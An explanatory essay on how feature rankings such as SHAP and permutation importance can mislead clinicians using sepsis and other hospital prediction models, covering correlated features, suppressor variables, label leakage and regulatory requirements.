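The clinicians who ignored Epic's sepsis module had complaints that a better list of factors would not fix. One emergency physician said staff who relied on it would usually be three to four hours behind. Alerts often arrived after a doctor had diagnosed sepsis and ordered tests and antibiotics, but hospital policy still required someone to respond. There were many false alarms, and the score did not indicate what to do next. Several clinicians also felt the module challenged their judgment by going straight to the final diagnosis.

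Clinicians asked for earlier warnings and help deciding which tests to order. Zhang and colleagues responded with a prototype called SepsisLab, which forecasts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and shows how uncertain the forecast is. It also ranks up to five missing lab tests by how much their results would reduce that uncertainty. A clinician can select a test, such as lactate, and see how the result might change the forecast before ordering it.

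This use of a ranking is more promising because it points to information the doctor does not yet have. Six clinicians responded well to the prototype, but they did not use it to treat patients, so its effect on diagnosis is unknown.

In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), fifteen clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals asked for alerts that lead to a clear next step, and many said that knowing how a tool was developed would help them trust it. One said an existing alert just displayed "a bunch of vital signs" and admitted to often dismissing it to clear the screen.

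### Why the interviews cannot isolate the ranking

No hospital in these studies compared the same system with and without its list of factors. The nurses at Duke trusted a system that had no list, while the Epic users ignored one that had percentages, but the two systems also differed in accuracy, timing, training and who received the alerts. A randomised trial of a whole system would not separate these effects either. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support Early Warning System*, for example, is the protocol for a trial of whether CONCERN reduces deaths, cardiac arrests and other bad outcomes, but even a clear benefit would not show whether the dashboard had contributed to it.

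The choice of participants also affects the results. Henry and colleagues invited people who had used TREWS for at least six months, so anyone who had given up on it earlier would be missing. Schwartz and colleagues did better by deliberately including clinicians who had not made CONCERN part of their routine, but participants knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team and may have held back criticism. Zhang and colleagues found their six clinicians through personal contacts and referrals, so the group may have had similar opinions.

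Continued use does not show that a system deserves trust. In a later evaluation at five hospitals, which Henry and colleagues cite, clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts. Sepsis was confirmed for only 38% of the assessed alerts, leaving about 17,400 without confirmed sepsis. That may be acceptable if it helps catch a deadly condition early, and it was probably an improvement on the hospital's previous alert. But the high response rate shows only that staff dealt with the alerts, as the system prompted them to, and is little evidence of how far they believed them.

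Personal experience also reveals some of a model's errors more readily than others. Clinicians notice false alarms because each one interrupts them, but they may never realize that a patient who deteriorated should have triggered an alert. TREWS missed 18% of sepsis cases in the same evaluation. A doctor on one ward would also struggle to notice that a model does badly for a small group of patients, so a hospital needs systematic records to find such errors.

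Usage logs could show how often clinicians look at the explanation. Clinicians open CONCERN's dashboard with a click, for example, which software can easily log. But no study of a hospital deployment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported whether clinicians opened the explanation, or whether those who did made different decisions.

### What regulators require

In the United States, software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. One is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. FDA's current nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), recommends that developers identify the model's inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and provide relevant information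 about the patient, including any missing data. The constraint that played down missing records in the insulin system's explanations would work against the recommendation on missing data.

FDA does not explicitly ask for a feature ranking in the guidance. It comes closest in an example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. FDA considers this software a device partly because clinicians cannot learn the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A developer could provide those variables without ranking them, or leave them out and have the software regulated as a device.

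Sepsis alarms would not qualify for the exemption from device regulation, however well they explained their output. FDA regards software for urgent decisions as a device because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning, which fits what TREWS users said about their working day.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't prescribe a feature ranking either. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt, and systems already on the market by then will have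 to comply only if their design changes substantially afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that the European Commission has proposed making the EU's medical device regulations the primary framework for these products, which could change how the AI Act applies to them.

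## How correlated features distort a ranking

Medical features are usually correlated. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure tend to rise together, and a very sick patient usually has many abnormal results at once. When features are correlated, a ranking can be correct by its own definition and still mislead a clinician. The worked examples below use linear models, so model complexity doesn't cause the problems they show. Unless stated otherwise, the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

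### Duplicate tests that share the credit

Suppose a model predicts deterioration from inflammation, with a weight of 2, and from age, with a weight of 1.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The hospital measures inflammation with both a standard and a high-sensitivity C-reactive protein test, and the standardized results are identical. If the fitting method divides the weight evenly between the tests, each gets a weight of 1 and age ranks first. If the developer drops one test and refits the model, the other gets the full weight of 2 and ranks above age.

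| Model | Feature | Weight | Mean absolute SHAP value | Error added by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both CRP tests | Standard CRP | 1 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Both CRP tests | High-sensitivity CRP | 1 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Both CRP tests | Age | 1.5 | 1.20 | 4.5 |
| One CRP test | CRP | 2 | 1.60 | 8.0 |
| One CRP test | Age | 1.5 | 1.20 | 4.5 |

The mean absolute SHAP value is the weight times 0.80, the average distance of a standardized feature from its mean. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that, in a linear model, shuffling a standardized feature of weight $w$ adds $2w^2$ to the squared error on average, and the last column uses this formula. Because the formula squares the weight, each duplicate gets a quarter of the importance that a single CRP test would have.

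The two models make the same prediction for every patient, but a doctor would conclude from the first model's ranking that age matters more than inflammation, and from the second's that inflammation matters more.

Weights of 2 and 0, or 0.5 and 1.5, would fit the data as well as an even split, so the choice depends on the fitting method and sometimes on chance. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this happens in boosted trees, which build a model one tree at a time, with each tree correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree uses one of two correlated features, the errors it leaves make later trees slightly more likely to use that feature again, and its small lead grows over hundreds of trees.

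One study tested the reproducibility of feature rankings on breast cancer data in which radius, perimeter and area all measure the size of the same tumour. It scored how well rankings from repeated runs agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The usual procedure of explaining the single best model scored 0.376, while averaging the SHAP values of many independently trained models scored 0.925. Retraining the same model with different random seeds and averaging the results came close, at about 0.86. In simulated data, a single large model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of all the methods.

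The same three researchers prove a theorem about this instability in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026). They call a ranking faithful if it orders features as the model does, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it has no ties. If one good model relies more on radius and another relies more on perimeter, no ranking can have all three properties, because any fixed order of the two features must be wrong for one of the models. They report that retrained models ordered some pairs of features in the breast cancer data differently up to 48% of the time, and that 68% of 77 public data sets showed instability.

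The proof is sound, but its definition of stability is very strict. Two models that rely on different features should have different rankings. The paper's formula for the size of the problem also greatly overestimates it. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts that boosted trees will use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as its partner, but the paper's own simulations found ratios of 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

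When two correlated features swap places in a ranking, the change does not always matter to a clinician. Radius and perimeter both measure the tumour's size, so their order hardly affects how a doctor reads the list. A swap between lactate and vasopressor dose would matter more, because lactate describes the patient's condition and the dose describes a doctor's response to it.

Defenders of rankings can deal with shared credit by grouping related features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proposes combining the SHAP values of dependent features to explain a prediction by group. Adding the values of the two CRP tests gives 1.60, which puts inflammation back above age at 1.20. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) reports that SHAP recovered the correct order of three groups in simulated data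 once the researchers averaged the values within each group. But averaging would fail in the CRP example, because it gives 0.80, which is still below age. Developers need to add the values when groups differ in size.

Someone also has to decide which correlated features to group. Two CRP tests are easy to group, but CRP and the white cell count are harder because they can change independently, although both reflect inflammation. A group labelled "inflammation" could hide a faulty feature that would be visible if each feature were listed separately.

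### Features that cancel noise

A feature can rank highly even though it has no relation to the disease. Suppose a laboratory marker is the sum of a disease signal and the drift of the machine that measures it, and another feature records the drift. The best model subtracts the drift from the marker:

$$\text{score}=\text{marker}-\text{drift}=(\text{signal}+\text{drift})-\text{drift}=\text{signal}$$

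The score now depends only on the disease. Statisticians call the drift feature a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues used a similar example in 2014 to show that the weights of a linear model can mislead.

Suppose one patient's marker is 3 units above average because of disease, and another's is equally high because of machine drift. The first patient's SHAP values are +3 for the marker and 0 for the drift. The second patient's are +3 and −3, which cancel out. A clinician reading the second patient's chart could easily conclude that drift protects against the disease.

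If the signal and the drift each have a variance of 1, the marker has a variance of 2. The mean absolute SHAP value is then 1.13 for the marker and 0.80 for the drift, so the drift gets about 71% as much credit as the marker. This percentage falls to about 68% if the signal is +1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones. Standardizing the marker would change its weight but not these SHAP values.

Drift can even rank first. If the same machine measures two markers with independent disease signals, and the score is the sum of those signals, the model has to subtract the drift twice. The mean absolute SHAP value of drift then rises to 1.60, while each marker's stays at 1.13. This setup is plausible because one analyser often runs many tests in a hospital laboratory.

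A suppressor can also look like a medical finding. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor testing for diabetes in patients who have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. They set the glucose reading to

$$\text{glucose}=85+0.4\times\text{carbohydrate}+40\times\text{diabetes}+\text{noise}$$

where carbohydrate is in grams and diabetes is 1 or 0. Leaving out the noise, a healthy person who ate 100 grams has a glucose of 125, and so does a person with diabetes who ate nothing. A good classifier therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes when breakfast can explain the glucose. The SHAP chart shows large breakfasts lowering the risk, although eating one does not prevent diabetes.

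*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how popular methods behave in a two-feature problem of this type. SHAP, LIME and permutation importance all assign importance to the suppressor whenever it is correlated with the noise in the other feature. Counterfactual explanations also do this, because the smallest change that reverses the decision includes a change to the suppressor. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), reports similar results but notes that the effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate.

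The ranking is arguably correct, because the model does use the drift and a faithful explanation should show this. If a hospital committee saw this irrelevant feature near the top and had it removed, the model would become less accurate. When half the patients are sick and the signal is +1 or −1, a model with both the marker and the drift classifies everyone correctly, while a model with the marker alone gets about 84% right.

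Some methods give the suppressor no credit. Haufe and colleagues proposed one that measures how each feature varies with the model's score across real patients. The marker rises with the score but the drift does not, so the drift gets zero importance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to explanations of single predictions by more complex models. On a benchmark, its method credited fewer irrelevant features than the alternatives did.

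These methods suit a researcher who wants to know which features are related to the disease, but they are less suitable for a hospital that wants to know which features the model relies on. If the drift sensor broke, the predictions would get worse, but the hospital could not foresee this from a list that gives drift a score of zero. Martin and Haufe point out that judging features one at a time can also miss those that matter only in combination.

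Their own solution keeps the combinations but uses a causal diagram. The software calculates what a feature would reveal if someone had set the other features to certain values rather than observed them. In the breakfast example, carbohydrate then receives no credit. Drawing the diagram requires knowing how the features affect one another and the disease. Researchers can do this for breakfast and glucose, but it is much harder for dozens of measurements in intensive care.

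Suppression also makes it harder to use a ranking to find faults. *Feature salience* (2026) considers a watermark on an image that a model uses only to cancel noise. An explanation may highlight the watermark as if the model were using it as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and feature attribution alone cannot distinguish the two uses. A model that uses a watermark as a shortcut may fail at a new hospital where the watermark is absent, whereas a model that subtracts drift still works where the machines do not drift, because it subtracts zero. Developers can find out which kind of model they have by testing it on data without the suspect feature's usual pattern.

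### Two versions of SHAP

Conditional SHAP fills in unknown features using data from patients whose known features resemble those of the patient being explained. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, fills them in using data from all patients.

Suppose a model outputs the value of feature $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Both features average 0, and a patient has a value of 2 for each. Given only that $x_2$ is 2, the conditional version estimates $x_1$ as 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The interventional version ignores the correlation and estimates $x_1$ as its average, 0.

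| What the software knows | Conditional prediction | Interventional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| Only $x_2$ | 1.8 | 0 |
| Both features | 2 | 2 |
| **SHAP value of $x_1$** | **1.1** | **2** |
| **SHAP value of $x_2$** | **0.9** | **0** |

Conditional SHAP credits $x_2$ with 1.8 points when it is added first and none when it is added second, an average of 0.9. This gives almost half the credit to a feature that the model does not use.

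Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that the interventional version is the right one. In their view, an explanation of a model should describe how the output changes when someone changes an input. They point out that Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version in theory but used the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was better than the theory and warn other researchers against "improving" it.

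Aas and colleagues argue that treating features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and they offer more accurate estimates of the conditional version. They consider an explanation wrong if it fails to reflect how features occur together in patients, whereas Janzing and colleagues consider it wrong if it credits an input that has no effect on the software's output.

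Interventional SHAP suits an engineer who wants to know how the output would change if someone typed a different number into the software, while conditional SHAP suits someone who wants to know how much a fact about the patient reveals about the model's output. A clinician looking at a bar chart usually cannot tell which version produced it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), however, advises against using such values for feature importance outside narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

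The choice has serious consequences if $x_2$ records a patient's race and $x_1$ is, for example, past spending on health care. Interventional SHAP gives race a value of 0, which could reassure an auditor even though the model's scores differ sharply between racial groups. Conditional SHAP gives it 0.9, which could lead the auditor to conclude that the model discriminates. But conditional SHAP would also give race 0.9 if $x_1$ were a direct measurement of the disease and one group really were sicker.

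Whether the proxy matters depends on why race and $x_1$ are correlated, and on whether a given value of $x_1$ means the same thing in each group. For example, spending may understate illness in patients who have trouble getting care. An auditor can check for such differences without SHAP by comparing predictions with actual outcomes in each group. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) splits a feature's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through other features. This would show how much of race's influence passes through spending, but the auditor would still have to decide whether that indirect influence is acceptable.

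A positive importance value for race does not prove that a model is unfair, even when the model uses race directly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that a model may use a protected attribute just to remove related noise from other features. For instance, if a device reads too high in patients with darker skin, a model could use recorded race to correct the reading. Removing race to make the model fairer might then make it less accurate for those patients.

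### Patients who could not exist

Permutation importance shuffles the values of one feature at a time. When two features are closely linked, this produces impossible patient records, such as one with a diastolic blood pressure higher than the systolic. The model was not trained on such records, so its errors on them may have little to do with its performance in a hospital.

Shuffling one of two correlated features can create many unusual records. If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.9, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 in real patients, and only about one patient in 370 has a gap more than three times that size. Shuffling one feature raises that share to about one record in three. A flexible model could predict perfectly for real patients but erratically for these new records, which would make the shuffled feature look vital.

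Shuffling is misleading even for a linear model, which extrapolates smoothly to such records. If each feature has weight $w$, shuffling either one adds $2w^2$ to the squared error, whatever the correlation. Removing the feature and refitting the model adds much less error, because the other feature carries most of the same information. The derivation in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* implies an increase of only $(1-0.9^2)w^2=0.19w^2$, less than a tenth as much. A hospital deciding whether it can stop ordering one of the tests should use the smaller number.

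Interventional SHAP also combines one patient's values with values from unrelated patients, which can produce impossible combinations. Conditional SHAP avoids most of this problem but can assign importance to features that the model doesn't use. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn in their guide for clinical researchers that partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies, can also include impossible combinations.

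Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that random forests favour correlated features because the trees tend to select them more often and ordinary shuffling then inflates their importance further. A feature with no effect of its own can gain importance because it is correlated with one that has an effect. In one simulation in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), pure noise features ranked above the true signals in a random forest's built-in ranking, averaged over 1,000 runs. This happened when some features were more correlated than others, but not when all were equally correlated.

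As a remedy, Strobl and colleagues propose shuffling a feature only among patients who are similar in the features linked to it. Diastolic pressures would then move only between patients with similar systolic pressures, so few of the shuffled records would describe impossible patients. Debeer and Strobl (2020) improved the method in *Conditional permutation importance revisited* and added a threshold that lets analysts choose how strictly to account for the other features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) proposed three further ways to reduce or eliminate the problem in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

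However, restricted shuffling can worsen the problem of shared credit. In the CRP example, patients who match on the standard test also have identical high-sensitivity results, so shuffling those results among them changes nothing. Both tests get an importance of zero, even though they carry the strongest signal in the model.

Some statisticians therefore defend ordinary shuffling. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* calls it "not outright wrong" to credit a feature that is merely correlated with an influential one, because there is more than one concept of importance. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that the extra credit can help researchers in genetic studies find the right region, since correlated markers often lie near the one that matters. It also found that ordinary shuffling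 did not favour correlated features when no feature had any relation to the outcome. This gives some reassurance to researchers searching for leads, but it does little to help a doctor who takes the top feature to be the reason for one patient's score.

*Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of donor organ quality and survival after transplantation, notes that shared information can also lower a feature's rank. Importance scores can be low when different combinations of features would predict the outcome equally well. An analyst therefore cannot correct for correlation by moving every correlated feature in the same direction.

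### What the impossibility theorem proves

SHAP values require care even when features are not correlated. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a limit on using SHAP values to work out what a model would predict if one of a patient's features changed. The limit applies even when the model has only one feature.

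Suppose a model uses only lactate and gives a patient with a lactate of 4 mmol/L a 40% risk of sepsis. If the average predicted risk is 10%, the SHAP value of lactate is +30 percentage points. This value only compares the patient with the average, so a clinician would be wrong to infer from it that the predicted risk would fall if lactate fell to 3.8. The SHAP value would be the same whether the model's risk curve was rising, flat or falling at a lactate of 4.

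The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Linear means that, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as proof that the two properties cannot coexist, which is a mistake.)

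Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a diagnostic test. Someone looks at a feature's share and decides which of two behaviours the model has near this patient, such as rising or falling risk. Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably the person recognises each behaviour, in the worst case over all the models under consideration. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\leq 1$$

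In the worst case, the explanation is no better than tossing a coin, which would score 0.5 on each, for a total of 1.

This holds under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the patient's value, and some of the patients used for comparison must lie outside the range of interest. Second, the family of possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the patient and differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, because changing a feature has the same effect everywhere, so an explanation can reveal that effect reliably.

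The theorem does not prove that every SHAP value is uninformative. The worst cases may be rare, and a developer who knows something about the model's shape can rule out many of them. The theorem also does not cover yes-or-no features, such as whether a patient is on a ventilator, because these have no range of nearby values. SHAP also still divides up a prediction in the way it is defined to.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem goes beyond worst cases. For one simple family of curves, they prove that the sign of the SHAP value gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and used explanations to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. On simple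 tables of data, LIME and the model's gradient (the slope of its output at that point) could do better, but on images all the methods were close to chance.

The sensitivity task is narrower than its name in the paper, "spurious features", suggests. The researchers counted a feature as influential if small changes in it moved the output more than usual. This test may not apply to a hospital identifier that a model uses as a shortcut, because an identifier can't change by a small amount. Poor results on this task therefore do not show that SHAP would fail to reveal such an identifier.

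They suggest instead deciding what someone needs to know and then querying the model many times. To learn how the predicted risk depends on lactate, the software can change the patient's lactate in small steps and plot the results. This is slower than reading one number, but it answers the clinician's question directly. If lactate is closely linked to other features, the steps should stay small, or the software will again make predictions for impossible patients.

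Simpler models are a more modest remedy. This theorem does not apply to a linear model, but the model can still have shared credit and suppressors, as the CRP and machine drift examples show. With a linear model, though, a developer can see the weights of both CRP tests, notice that they measure the same thing and delete one before any clinician sees the ranking.

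## Misleading top features in models built on health records

Hospital records describe both how sick patients were and what staff did. A model trained on these records will use both kinds of information if both help it predict. A feature ranking doesn't separate the two, so an entry such as "asthma" or "lactate" looks like a fact about the patient's body even when its influence comes from how staff responded.

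### Treatment that makes a dangerous condition look safe

The best-known example comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.)

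A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Their explanation was that doctors considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The doctors' explanation is convincing, but it rests on their judgement because the 2015 paper gives no treatment figures to confirm it.

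The prediction could be correct for the patients in the data and still be dangerous for deciding whom to admit, because the model estimated one risk and the hospital needed another:

$$\text{risk learned}=P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, usual care})$$

$$\text{risk needed}=P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, sent home})$$

Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, but 20% would die at home. The model learns to predict a 5% risk of death for these patients, less than half the 10.86% death rate in the data that Caruana and colleagues analysed. A hospital that relied on this prediction would send them home, where 20% would die. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because doctors would have sent those with asthma to intensive care too.

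Whether the asthma entry is a fault therefore depends on how people use the model. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who need to know what happens under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use with patients. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could easily correct this by changing one weight. They could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks too, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home.

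Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible but still readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

$$\text{risk score}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The readable model's AUC was 0.858, slightly above the random forest's 0.846, so readability did not reduce accuracy on this task. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and a developer could set the asthma term to zero or redraw the graph to show a higher risk.

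An ordinary global ranking would have been less likely to expose the problem. A list of average absolute SHAP values shows how much asthma matters but not in which direction, and doctors expect asthma to matter in pneumonia. The list would also rank asthma fairly low if few patients had it. If one patient in ten has asthma and it lowers the risk score by 0.3, its SHAP value is −0.27 for patients with asthma and +0.03 for everyone else. The average absolute value is only 0.054, a fifth of the size for patients with asthma. The local ranking for a patient with asthma would show the negative sign if it was long enough to include asthma.

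Correcting the model is also difficult. Setting the asthma term to zero makes the model treat asthma as harmless, which the doctors did not believe. Changing the term to show a higher risk means guessing how much higher, because the data contain too little about asthmatics who went without intensive treatment. Sending patients home to find out would be unethical. Retraining the model without the asthma feature could let correlated features, such as wheezing, take over some of its effect.

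Treatments can also rank highest for a single patient. Caruana and colleagues' second model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning, and the six features that raised the score most were all drugs, including chemotherapy, steroids and a treatment for nausea. A doctor could infer that the patient had a serious cancer that was not responding well. As with sedatives in intensive care, the drugs may only indicate how sick the patient was.

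### Test orders that record a doctor's concern

A health record contains both the result of a laboratory test and the fact that someone ordered it at a particular time. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well each predicted whether patients would be alive three years after the study year ended, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals.

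For 233 of 272 types of test (86%), whether a doctor ordered the test, regardless of its result, was significantly associated with whether the patient survived, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these types, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

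Agniel and colleagues compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same type. For 36 of the 210 types of test they compared, neither the result nor the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the remaining 174 (68%).

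Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is very sick, so a normal result at 4 am was a worse sign than an abnormal one in the afternoon. Inpatients have more of the early-morning tests, but this difference in clinical setting explained only part of the gap in survival.

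Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models that examined one type of test at a time, so these counts don't show that the timing of tests dominates most medical models. A full model would also include the patient's diagnoses and medications. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test can carry biological information. The findings do show that training strongly favors the use of ordering patterns if developers allow it.

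Test-ordering patterns can affect a model even if it has no feature called "test ordered". In the pneumonia data, software entered a zero when a test had no result, and the readable model lowered the predicted risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen was zero. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically did not order the test for patients who looked healthy. A SHAP chart could show "blood urea nitrogen 0" lowering the risk, and a hurried reader might conclude that the patient's kidneys were healthy when nobody had tested them.

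The heart-rate graph showed a similar problem. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found no recorded heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently considered these patients normal, and the data set recorded their heart rates as zero. If the researchers had seen only "heart rate" in a ranking, they would have had no reason to check.

A model that learns from test orders can fail the patients who most need it, those whose illness a doctor has overlooked. If the doctor orders no tests, the missing results may lower the patient's score and support the doctor's mistake. A change in hospital policy can also affect the scores. If a hospital starts measuring lactate in every emergency patient, an order no longer means that a doctor is worried, and a model that treats it as a warning will give too many patients a high score. The insulin system's constraint on missing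 records would hide this kind of dependence on test orders.

Removing patients with incomplete records does not solve the problem. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics and found that the sickest group had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore train the model mostly on sick people.

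Agniel and colleagues argue against discarding doctors' ordering patterns as noise, because these patterns capture a doctor's experience and intuition. CONCERN deliberately uses patterns in nurses' documentation in a similar way, which can alert other staff to a nurse's concern.

### Sepsis models that follow the doctor's suspicion

The problem is worse when the recorded action is a response to the disease the model is supposed to predict, which is called label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 14:00 and orders antibiotics. A model that updates every 20 minutes picks up the order by 14:20 and sends an alert. At 14:55, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In a standard test, this alert counts as correct and 35 minutes early, although the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

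*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this problem in Epic's sepsis model, which includes antibiotics among its features. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers took the first such order as a sign that someone suspected sepsis and measured the model's performance with and without the predictions made after it.

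| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers the period when an alert would help most, and in that period the model was no better than guessing. About 5% of all patients developed sepsis, so a patient the model flagged was no more likely than average to develop it.

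The share of the decline that comes from leakage is harder to estimate, because predicting sepsis earlier is also more difficult and gives the model less data. Among patients with sepsis, the median number of clinical orders in the record was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders. When they excluded predictions made after the first order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison is fair, the difficulty of early prediction could account for about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 decline, and the remaining 0.06 would be a rough estimate of its extra dependence on doctors' actions.

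The figure of 0.47 also does not show that the model was systematically wrong. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, point out that longer stays tend to produce higher peaks by chance. If all scores were independent random numbers, a sepsis patient with $n$ scores would have a higher peak than another patient with $m$ scores with probability

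$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

If the sepsis patient has 15 scores and the other patient has 30, a useless model would get an AUC of 0.33 instead of 0.5. The effect would be smaller for real patients because their scores change slowly. But it could still have lowered the Epic model's AUC somewhat, because patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, while the others typically stayed for 86 hours. In any case, the AUC of 0.87 does not have the same practical value, because it includes predictions made after patients already had sepsis.

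The researchers found the problem by changing which predictions they counted, without using a feature ranking. A ranking that put antibiotics near the top might have helped a developer looking for leakage, but it would look medically sensible to a doctor at the bedside, because antibiotics are the standard treatment for sepsis. The physician at Duke who suspected that Sepsis Watch was reacting to blood cultures had noticed the timing of the calls, which a list of features does not usually show.

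Epic's training label was also part of the problem. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model's developers defined sepsis onset as the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. They therefore trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis. When researchers at Michigan Medicine used a definition closer to official ones, they measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

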